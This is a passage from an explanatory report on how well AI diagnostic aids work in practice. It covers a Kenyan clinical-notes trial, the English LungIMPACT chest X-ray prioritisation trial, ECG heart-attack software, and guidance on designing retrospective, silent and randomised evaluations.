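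The Kenyan trial's figures for specific treatment decisions provide a similar check, and they don't show the gains expected from a tool that greatly improved care. Clinicians with the tool did not prescribe antibiotics more appropriately or find more cases of high blood pressure, although the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients with fever and could have missed a moderate improvement. The one clear gain was financial, as antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with the tool and running the model cost 4 cents.

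### What a 14-day measure can miss

Better notes may also reflect better care whose benefits the trial could not detect. Many conditions that a checking tool might catch cause harm over years. A patient whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed will usually feel no worse two weeks later.

NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert about his fast heart rate prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. His cold would then probably have cleared up, and the trial would have recorded a success. The outcome measure could therefore overlook a missed diagnosis, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

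More return visits can accompany better care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may go to another clinic. If the tool discouraged unnecessary prescriptions, some of the resulting visits could have counted as failures if the panel judged that the patient's symptoms were unresolved.

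### How many patients a larger trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. This was ambitious for a tool that gives advice. For smaller effects, the usual formula gives the number of patients needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

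The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information than a patient of someone else. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5, and they expected to lose 10% of patients. The last column applies the same allowances:

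| Fall to be detected | Patients per group, before allowances | Total patients, with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 244,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 182,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. With its actual number of patients, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

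The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. The table's figures for those events are of the same order of magnitude. In the NPR story, Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, says about 139,000 patients would be needed because treatment failures are so rare. But 139,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about a quarter as many.

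Even a trial of 36,000 patients would need around 400 clinicians, because the factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician. Penda employs a little over 100. If the researchers' assumption about clustering is right, 103 clinicians could never provide as much information as 10,800 independent patients per group, however many people they treated. A larger trial would have to include other clinics.

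### Two readings of the trial

The trial is compatible with AI Consult having no meaningful benefit for patients. In the raw count, more treatments failed with the tool, and an apparent benefit emerged only after adjustment. Antibiotic prescribing and the detection of high blood pressure did not improve. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, which limits how much even excellent advice can help. The improvement the panel saw in the notes may mostly reflect better documentation rather than better care, as the Nigerian study suggests it could.

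The results are equally compatible with a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Several features of the trial could also have hidden a real effect. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have just spent weeks using the tool, and Korom and colleagues found signs that users learned to avoid errors before any alert appeared. Penda also had an unusually thorough system of audits and feedback, so it had less room for improvement than an ordinary clinic.

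The evidence fits the second reading slightly better, because the adjusted analysis is more appropriate and most of its range lies on the side of benefit. But it clearly counts against a large effect, such as the halving the researchers had planned for. The University of Birmingham quotes Mateen calling the result "reassuring but also sobering". That seems fair, except that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

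A modest benefit could still justify the cost. Running the model for all of Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits would cost about $16,000. If five in every 1,000 patients avoided a treatment failure, there would be 2,000 fewer failures a year, at about $8 each, not counting software development, coaching or clinicians' time. At the unfavourable end of the range, there would be 400 more failures a year.

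## The LungIMPACT trial of faster chest X-ray reading

The LungIMPACT trial measured the speed of diagnosis directly. The Hannover researchers had estimated from old files how much sooner an aid might have led to a diagnosis, and the Kenyan trial had measured whether patients recovered within two weeks. At five English NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, the LungIMPACT researchers switched AI prioritisation of chest X-rays on or off on random days and counted the days from each patient's X-ray to a diagnosis of lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that staff read X-rays sooner with prioritisation on, but patients were not diagnosed significantly sooner.

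The software, qXR, comes from the Indian company Qure.ai. It marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray and can label 29 types of finding, such as a nodule (a small round spot) or fluid around the lung. It uses only the image, so nobody has to enter symptoms.

### What qXR did on finished X-rays

Tests on existing X-rays had given fairly good results. In *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, qXR had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 77% for nodules, and it classed as normal only one of 59 X-rays from patients with lung cancer or cancer that had spread to the lungs. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* studied 317 people with tuberculosis and 612 without it, and found a sensitivity of 71% for computer-aided reading, compared with 56% for radiologists. *A Case Series From a Multicentric Study*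 cites a sensitivity of 85% for nodules, but notes that most studies of such tools have used retrospective data and that few have followed what happened to patients.

Speed was also part of the case for the software. An X-ray normally waits in a queue until a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reports on it. According to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, the NHS reported on only 22–26% of chest X-rays the same day, and many waited for weeks. An X-ray that shows a tumour waits as long as a normal one unless somebody notices the tumour. Software can check every image immediately and move the suspicious ones to the front.

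The researchers hoped that faster X-ray reading would speed up the rest of the process too. England's national guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), patients might be asked to wait while staff checked the result, and might then have a CT scan before going home. Qure.ai described the same sequence in *Accelerating lung cancer diagnosis through LungIMPACT trial* (2023). The researchers planned for the time to diagnosis to fall by ten days, which they considered conservative because an earlier trial had cut it by 31 days.

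### A test of queue order

The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 and included adults whose family doctors had sent them for a chest X-ray. On prioritisation days, the software flagged X-rays it classed as abnormal so that staff could report them first. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. The analysis included 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 of them from prioritisation days. Randomising days at each trust should have evened out differences in staffing, and those who verified the dates of scans and diagnoses did not know which group a patient was in.

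The AI's markings were available in both groups by the time someone wrote the report. LungIMPACT therefore tested whether getting the AI's result immediately rather than later helps, and it cannot show whether AI helps people read X-rays more accurately. Clarke and Ndwandwe (2025), in *Health Economic Analysis Plan*, point out that the most common practice in the NHS is to use no AI, an option the trial did not include. Woznitza and colleagues chose this design because they were not asking patients for individual consent. This kept the trial close to everyday practice, and only one person opted out.

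The researchers also left the rest of the process unchanged. Staff could arrange a same-day CT scan for patients in either group if local procedures allowed it, but the researchers did not reserve scanner slots or require anyone to act on an alert.

### Faster reports and the same wait for a diagnosis

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
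| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, where the report's code requested one | 7 days | 6 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time is statistically significant. The time to a CT scan, 53 days, is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes scans that patients had months later for unrelated reasons.

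Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, 269 with prioritisation and 289 without. The geometric mean time to diagnosis, an average that limits the influence of a few very long waits, was 0.98 times as long with prioritisation as without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16). For a 46-day wait, the interval runs from about eight days faster to seven days slower, so the planned ten-day gain is unlikely but a gain of a few days remains possible. The cancers were at similar stages in both groups.

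Prioritisation may have slightly increased the number of early CT scans. There were 1,452 scans within 14 days of the X-ray with prioritisation and 1,314 without, or about 34 and 30 per 1,000 patients. That difference is larger than chance would usually produce if patients were independent, though patients X-rayed on the same day are not entirely independent. Woznitza and colleagues compared the timing of these early scans because so many scans overall were unrelated to the original X-ray. The median was eight days in both groups, but this comparison cannot detect an increase in the number of early scans. Even if prioritisation caused the extra scans, they did not lead to more cancer diagnoses or to significantly faster ones.

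### Why 13 hours could not save much

The trial's result is less surprising if we compare the time saved on reports with the whole wait:

share of the wait saved = 13 hours / (46 days × 24 hours) = 13 / 1,104 ≈ 1.2%

The 13-hour difference is for all X-rays, and the time saved may have been greater for those moved up the queue. But even if the software had flagged every cancer and someone had reported each flagged X-ray immediately, the typical patient would have saved only the 47 hours that a report normally took, about 4% of the 46-day wait. A ten-day gain was possible only if later steps also became faster.

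The time saved by faster reading can also be lost at the next step. If a hospital's next free CT appointment is on Thursday of the following week, a patient whose X-ray report is ready on Tuesday evening instead of Wednesday morning will still have the scan on that Thursday.

No trial of realistic size could have detected a saving of 13 hours. By the researchers' calculation, they needed 265 cancers per group to detect a difference of ten days. The number needed rises with the square of the ratio between the two differences:

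265 × (10 / 0.54)² ≈ 91,000 cancers per group

At about six cancers per 1,000 X-rays, this would require some 30 million X-rays, almost 14 years' worth of the chest X-rays that family doctors in England request. LungIMPACT was large enough for its purpose of testing whether faster reports would lead to faster care.

### The trial in which radiographers reported immediately

The ten-day estimate came from a trial without AI that some of the same researchers had run at Homerton University Hospital in London in 2017 and 2018. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions. In some, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left, and in the others within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

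| | Radiographer trial | LungIMPACT |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 8,682 at one hospital | 93,326 at five trusts |
| What the researchers changed | Report before the patient left, and a same-day CT scan offered if it was suspicious | Order of the reporting queue |
| Median time to report | Under 1 hour, compared with 1 hour | 34 hours, compared with 47 |
| Lung cancers | 49 | 558 |
| Median time to diagnosis | 32 days, compared with 63 | 44 days, compared with 46 |

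Faster reporting cannot by itself explain the London result. The comparison group's reports were ready after a median of one hour, so immediate reporting saved only about an hour, yet patients got their diagnosis a month sooner. The difference was that patients in the immediate group were still in the building, and the hospital offered those with a suspicious X-ray a CT scan on the same day. Fifteen of the 49 patients with cancer had a same-day CT scan. The researchers attribute the earlier diagnosis to rapid progress to CT.

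The size of that gain is much less certain than its direction. With 49 cancers and a p-value of 0.03, the data fit anything from a very large effect to almost none. The researchers also changed their planned main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, for the sensible reason that the date of diagnosis is easier to establish. Patients who turned out not to have cancer left the urgent pathway no sooner with immediate reporting (30 days, compared with 27), although a quick CT scan should have helped them too. A nearby hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, but that figure is based on only 11 cancers.

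The contrast with LungIMPACT nevertheless fits what happened at the hospitals, where prioritisation did not get patients to the scanner the way the London radiographers had. Among more than 93,000 X-rays, only 172 led to a CT scan on the same day, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without. Another 305 patients had one within 72 hours, also split almost evenly between the two groups.

Woznitza and colleagues summarise two before-and-after studies that are hard to interpret because the hospitals made other changes alongside introducing AI for chest X-rays. At a Scottish hospital, the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process. At another hospital, the time to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days, also alongside an extensive reorganisation. Without a randomised comparison, it would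 be easy to credit the AI with improvements that were due to the extra staff or the reorganisation.

### No free slot at the scanner

Staff at the trial sites had foreseen the problem. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed radiologists, radiographers and others before and after the software arrived. Several said faster reports would be of little use without free CT slots. One radiologist said each added same-day scan would delay someone else's. The cost analysis of the Hannover patients, which treated a correct suggestion as a diagnosis, left out this kind of wait.

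One hospital had little to gain from faster X-ray reading because it already had 13 radiographers who could write reports and offered same-day CT scans to patients with abnormal X-rays. Patients interviewed for the study described delays that began earlier, when their family doctor dismissed their symptoms and did not send them for an X-ray. X-ray software cannot shorten these delays, and they do not appear in LungIMPACT's figures because the trial counted time from the X-ray.

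The trial's leaders drew the same conclusion. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. They recommend that an alert should trigger an immediate human check and, if that confirms the suspicion, booked tests and appointments. This approach is plausible but untested, and the London radiographers did something similar without software. AI might still help by reducing the number of X-rays that someone has to read while the patient waits.

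### When the software and the report disagreed

The software and the written report disagreed about at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts re-read 26,505 of these and recommended action in 4,994 cases (19%), most often action by the family doctor. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases (24%), but this number appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody re-read.

Many of the disagreements were false alarms. For opacities, which are hazy or dense patches on the lung, the experts rejected 11,284 of the software's findings and confirmed 7,931. Reporting staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. But on prioritisation days, a false alarm also moved an X-ray up the queue, which made the queue less useful for patients who needed priority.

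The more interesting disagreements concern the 558 people who had lung cancer:

| Written report | Software | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The software flagged 503 of the 558 patients (90%). The X-ray reports for 53 of the flagged patients listed no abnormality, and their median wait was 68 days longer than that of patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the software and the report. If a second look had saved each of the 53 patients 68 days, the total saving would be about 3,600 days, while moving all 503 flagged patients forward by 13 hours would save about 270 days.

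This comparison favours the software. An X-ray counted as abnormal if it showed any finding, including an enlarged heart, so some of the 53 flags may have had nothing to do with the cancer. The person writing the report could see the flag and had dismissed it, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which that was a definite error. Cancers that are hard to see may also take longer to diagnose whatever anyone does. Still, it seems that more time could be saved in these patients than in the queue. Arjun Nair, a radiologist on the trial, told UCLH that these cases interested the team most.

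Other recent work also focuses on missed cancers. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed cancers, about one in 2,400. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports an American study that tested a version of qXR on X-rays in which doctors had initially missed lung cancer. A count of detected cancers does not show how soon doctors would have found them without AI, and the American study again used completed cases.

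### The rollout after the trial

Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals like those in the trial leave out queue prioritisation when they install AI for chest X-rays. Less than three months later, the British government announced £20 million to bring AI tools for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology proven and promises faster diagnoses. The announcement presents the tools mainly as a second pair of eyes for radiologists, a use LungIMPACT did not test, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory.

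The announcement's evidence for speed is that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. These figures describe reporting, the one step that LungIMPACT also sped up, and they may not be comparable.

Qure.ai's own evidence has the same limitation. In *AI Speeds Up Lung Cancer Detection in North East London* (2025), the company reports that the time to report the most urgent chest X-rays at Barts Health, a London trust, fell from 13 days to 5. If later waits there are about 44 days, as in LungIMPACT, the eight days saved would be 14% of the total, compared with 1.2% in the trial. Queue order could therefore matter more at hospitals with long backlogs, provided that the days saved are not lost in a longer wait for a CT scan. Woznitza and colleagues limit their conclusion to places where staff already read X-rays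 fairly quickly. Researchers in Glasgow are running another trial, which uses Qure.ai's software to prioritise chest X-rays and measures the time to CT in patients with lung cancer.

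## How the results compare, and study designs between a retrospective test and a trial

The researchers in the seven cases observed different steps between a correct answer and a healthier patient. The table shows which steps they observed and where the possible benefit disappeared or was not tested.

| Case | What researchers measured | Who used the aid | Steps they observed | Where the benefit disappeared or remained untested |
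|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada DX in Hannover | Months between a correct suggestion and the diagnosis | A researcher who knew the diagnosis | The aid's answer | Everything after the suggestion remained untested |
| Cost study of the same patients | Doctors' fees after the suggestion | Nobody, since it reused the earlier results | None | The calculation treated a suggestion as a diagnosis |
| Ada on new patients | Accuracy | A study doctor in Basel, patients in Germany | Entering the facts, the aid's answer | Many answers were wrong, and the effect on care remained untested |
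| Symptom checkers on written cases | Accuracy of diagnoses and triage advice | Mostly researchers and students | The aid's answer | What patients would type and do remained largely untested |
| Oxford chatbot study | Conditions named and care chosen | Members of the public acting as patients | Entering the facts, the aid's answer, believing it | Users left out facts and passed over correct suggestions |
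| AI Consult in Kenya | Treatment failure within 14 days | Clinical officers | Reading the advice, acting on it, patients' recovery | Clinicians left much advice unused, and any benefit was too small to detect |
| LungIMPACT | Days from X-ray to cancer diagnosis | Staff who report X-rays | Faster report, CT scan, diagnosis | Patients waited as long as before for the scan |

The gains seem to shrink as the studies become more realistic. These seven cases cannot establish whether this is true in general, because they involve different software, diseases and users and are not a random sample of studies of diagnostic aids. They do show that the step that limits the benefit varies from case to case. A chatbot that asked better questions might have helped the Oxford participants, but it would not have freed a CT slot in an English hospital.

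### Heart tracings from old records and from new patients

It would be more informative to compare retrospective and prospective results for one disease and one type of software. Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, did this for software that looks for heart attacks in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pooled ten studies with 94,510 participants:

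| | Seven retrospective studies (95% confidence interval) | Three prospective studies (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% (83.5–96.6) | 66.2% (63.3–69.0) |
| Specificity | 96.9% (93.6–98.5) | 93.0% (64.1–99.0) |
| Positive predictive value | 80.2% (55.2–93.0) | 47.7% (22.9–73.7) |

Out of every 100 heart attacks, software missed about 8 in the retrospective studies and 34 in the prospective ones. The two groups of studies tested different systems on different patients, so this difference of 26 percentage points in sensitivity cannot be attributed to study design alone.

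The type of heart attack matters a great deal. In a STEMI, the ECG shows a characteristic raised segment. In an NSTEMI it does not, and doctors rely more on blood tests. The pooled sensitivity was 94.4% for STEMI and 65.0% for NSTEMI. Several of the retrospective studies looked only for STEMI, whereas the largest prospective study, from South Korea, looked for heart attacks of any kind. If s is the share of heart attacks that are STEMIs, then:

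sensitivity = 94.4% × s + 65.0% × (1 − s)

The software would find 88.5% of heart attacks if s were 80% and 73.8% if s were 30%. A difference in the mix of patients could therefore produce a gap of about 15 points even if the software worked equally well in both settings. For patient mix to explain the whole observed gap, s would have to be about 93% in the retrospective studies and 4% in the prospective ones. That is implausible, partly because one of the prospective studies was about STEMI.

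Doctors also diagnose STEMI largely from the ECG. Software that detects STEMI recognises the pattern that led to the diagnosis, much as Ada DX did when it received the findings from the diagnosis visit.

The prospective figure depends heavily on one product, since the Korean study supplied 8,493 of the 10,012 patients. Meanwhile, Gaelzer and colleagues judged five of the ten studies to have a high risk of bias, often because the researchers had excluded patients inappropriately, which tends to make software look better. Exaggeration therefore probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can say how much. Researchers could find out by running one fixed version of the software on a hospital's old ECGs and then on those of newly arriving patients, with the same rules for including patients.

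Gaelzer and colleagues conclude that the software has "consistently high sensitivity" for both types of heart attack, but their own figure for NSTEMI implies that it misses about a third of NSTEMIs.

### How many studies are randomised trials

Randomised trials make up a tiny part of the research on language models in medicine. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, about one in 240 of all the studies counted. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30.

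The researchers used language models to help sort the papers, so the counts may be slightly off. They also stopped collecting papers before the Kenyan trial appeared, but a few more trials would hardly change the proportion.

Live or prospective testing is a little more common in emergency medicine, at least among studies about putting AI tools into use. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found 20 such studies that evaluated a tool. Eight tested it live or prospectively, seven used only retrospective data and two assessed it after its introduction. Successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the electronic record and a good fit with clinicians' work than with the algorithm's performance.

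### Trials that found a benefit

None of the seven cases produced clear evidence that patients did better, but some trials of AI in medicine have been more successful. In the EAGLE trial (Yao and colleagues, 2021), software checked ECGs that doctors had ordered for other reasons for signs of a weakly pumping heart. The researchers randomised 120 American primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the software's results or not. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the others, or about five more per 1,000.

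A 2024 trial by Lin and colleagues measured deaths among almost 16,000 patients in Taiwan. The software used the ECG to identify patients at high risk of dying and warned their doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The relative reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 30%. The software predicted the risk of death rather than naming a disease, so it is a diagnostic aid only in a loose sense.

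The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening included about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and they did 44% fewer readings with the software.

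In all three trials, the software worked on a recording or an image that the clinic already had, so nobody needed to type in symptoms or decide to open a program. Its result went to someone who could act on it, and a follow-up test was usually available. The London radiographers, who worked without AI, had similar advantages. The successes were chosen after the fact, so they cannot prove that these features made the difference, but that explanation is consistent with the failures. AI Consult also ran automatically, though, and its effect on patients is still uncertain.

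### Building a more informative retrospective test

Most developers will not start with a trial of 20,000 patients, and they shouldn't. But they could learn much more from finished cases than the Hannover researchers did. The table lists seven design choices, along with what researchers should disclose under STARD-AI, the main reporting guideline for such studies.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | What STARD-AI asks researchers to report |
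|---|---|---|
| Include every eligible patient from a set period, with or without the disease | A set of confirmed cases cannot produce false alarms | Whether the series is consecutive, random or a convenience sample, and what the people without the disease had |
| Fix the software version before opening the cases | Developers can adapt the software to the test | The version, and how the developers trained and tested it |
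| Keep the diagnosis from the people who enter the data | Hindsight affects which findings they enter | Whether they could see the reference result |
| Enter only what doctors knew at each visit | Later findings give the diagnosis away | The time between the aid's result and the reference diagnosis |
| Have several people enter each case | A single user may be unusually skilled | The intended user and the expertise required |
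| Give doctors the same records | Doctors may have had the same suspicion | How they compared accuracy |
| Convert the time advantage into time saved under stated assumptions | A suggestion is not yet a diagnosis | No specific item |

Including everyone is easy when the disease is common. Knitza could recruit patients with and without inflammatory disease together, because more than a third of those referred had one. For a rare disease, researchers can enter all the patients who have it and a random sample of the others from the same clinic. Suppose that 10,000 patients visited a clinic and 50 had the disease. The researchers enter those 50 and a random 500 of the other 9,950. The aid flags 30 of the 50 and 25 of the 500. Each person in the sample stands for 19.9 people, so:

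positive predictive value = 30 / (30 + 25 × 19.9) ≈ 6%

Without this weighting, the result would be 30 of 55, or 55%. Patients who never got a diagnosis should stay in the study as a separate group, because researchers cannot count a flag on them as right or wrong.

Fixing the version takes more care with language models, since a company can change a model that runs on its servers. Researchers should save every output, which STARD-AI also covers, and put each question to the model several times. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, found that most used each question only once, so they could not show how much the answers vary. For software that learns from cases, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, recommend testing on later cases than those used for training, and keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set.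 If one patient's records are in both, the software may recognise the patient instead of the disease.

Blinding works better if the people entering the data see patients with and without the disease in mixed order, because knowing that every patient has a rare disease partly unblinds them. At the end, the researchers can ask them to guess each diagnosis. If nearly all the guesses are right, the records probably revealed the diagnoses.

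A test result should enter the record on the date it arrived. If a doctor takes blood on March 3 and the result arrives on March 10, dating it March 3 would give the aid the result a week before the doctor had it.

When a study compares an aid with doctors, both should work from records cut off at the same visit, and the doctors should not see the aid's suggestions. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for judging the risk of bias in comparisons between tests. It covers whether researchers used both tests on the same patients or allocated patients at random, and whether those interpreting one test were blind to the other's results. Doctors reading old files cannot question the patient, so researchers should also record when the treating doctors first wrote down that they suspected the diagnosis.

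Researchers can then estimate the time saved as in the example of the ten invented patients, but under several assumptions about use. An aid might be able to save 8 months per patient on average, after allowing for missed patients and the time that confirmation takes. If 5% of patients have doctors who use the aid, act on it and confirm the disease, the actual average saving is 0.4 months. It is 1.6 months at 20% and 4 months at 50%. To save a month on average, the aid would have to lead to a confirmed diagnosis in one patient in eight. Readers can judge whether that is realistic, which they cannot do with a single median.

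### What STARD-AI requires

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts the STARD 2015 guideline to AI by adding or modifying 18 items. According to the study protocol *AUDIT-AI*, 14 of these items are new. They include the source of the data, the people who labelled it, commercial interests, and any analysis of errors and fairness. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also covers whether the test data reflect how common the disease would be among the people the software is intended for. The Hannover study's test data did not reflect this.

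STARD-AI covers what researchers report about accuracy studies, whether retrospective or prospective, but not how they design them. A study could comply even if someone who knew the diagnosis entered the data, as long as the researchers disclosed it. This disclosure is still useful because readers can then discount the result.

### Silent running

An aid that does well on old records can next run silently on current patients, as Ada's app did in the Erlangen emergency department. Researchers then don't have to reconstruct what doctors knew at each visit, because the software receives information as it arrives.

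Silent running can show how many alarms staff would face. If a department sees 200 patients a day and the aid wrongly flags 5% of them, staff would face 10 false alarms a day. Silent running can also show, for example, that half the laboratory results arrive too late for the software to use. It takes a long time for rare diseases, because it needs as many patients as any other prospective study.

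The main limit of silent running, as in Basel, is that nobody acts on the output. It also raises an ethical problem if researchers see the suggestions immediately, because they may notice that the software has flagged a dangerous disease the doctors have missed. They need a rule, agreed in advance, for when to alert the doctors.

### Small live studies and DECIDE-AI

After silent running, a few clinicians can start using the aid with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline for this stage, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They distinguish live evaluation, in which decisions directly affect patients, from "shadow mode", another name for silent running.

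DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often and why users departed from the software's recommendations, and how users' performance changed with practice. They should also report errors, any harm, and every change to the software during the study, with its date, reason and effect. Developers can then improve an aid at this stage, as Ada's doctors did during the Hannover test, and readers can still learn what difference the changes made.

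DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues explain that these early studies are usually too small to show whether an aid works better than ordinary care, and that they are meant to find out whether people can use it safely. This is sensible, but it means a successful early study is not evidence of benefit. The guideline also leaves out users' trust in the software because researchers have no agreed way to measure it, even though trust influences whether a correct suggestion has any effect.

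### Randomised studies of doctors on written cases

To test how doctors respond to an aid without involving patients, researchers can randomise the doctors and give them written cases, as in the recent ALLIANCE trial. Its registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes a comparison between Prof. Valmed, a language model certified as a medical product, and conventional decision support. MedPage Today reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three published cases of rare inflammatory diseases.

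Doctors with the aid put the correct disease first in 33.3% of cases and doctors without it in 35.0%. When the researchers counted a correct disease anywhere among three suggestions, doctors with the aid did better, at 49.2% compared with 39.2%, but this could be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.291 implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 29 points better with the aid, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit.

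The trial also shows why a comparison group is necessary. Doctors in the aid group first answered without help, and 22% of their answers were correct. That rose to 33% with the aid, but the other doctors reached 35% with their usual resources. The aid group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, even though they were no more accurate than their colleagues.

Prof. Valmed on its own was also right in 33.3% of cases. The researchers saw signs that the doctors relied on it too much, which may explain the identical score, although the match could be a coincidence. In the earlier trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than the model alone, and took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without it. Perhaps the students spent the extra time checking the suggestions,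 while the ALLIANCE doctors, who were quicker with the aid, accepted more of them.

Other studies don't settle whether such aids save time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of clinicians working with language models and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. The order of work may matter too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomised 70 clinicians to study how AI fits into diagnosis.

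All these studies are limited because someone has already collected and selected the facts. The doctors also know they are in a study, and no patient has to wait or pay for a test. A written case therefore tests whether the user reads and believes the answer, but not whether anything happens afterwards.

### Before-and-after studies

A hospital that introduces an aid for everyone can compare its patients before and after. This comparison is cheap and covers the whole process from first visit to treatment. But other things change too, as they did at the Scottish hospital that hired staff while introducing AI for chest X-rays.

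A second hospital without the aid makes such a result easier to interpret. Suppose that the wait falls from 60 to 50 days at the hospital with the aid, and from 58 to 52 days at a similar hospital without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(60 − 50) − (58 − 52) = 4 days

This removes any trend that the two hospitals share, such as one caused by a national campaign, but not changes at only one of them. Hospitals also tend to buy software after an unusually bad year, and waits often improve after a bad year anyway.

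### Cluster-randomised trials

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns the aid to clinics or teams rather than to individual patients. If the same doctor treated patients with and without the aid, they could apply what they learned from it to both groups. The EAGLE trial randomised 120 teams in this way.

The price is the loss of information that also affected the Kenyan trial, because patients of the same team tend to have similar results. With m patients per cluster and a correlation ρ between patients in the same cluster:

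effective number of patients = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

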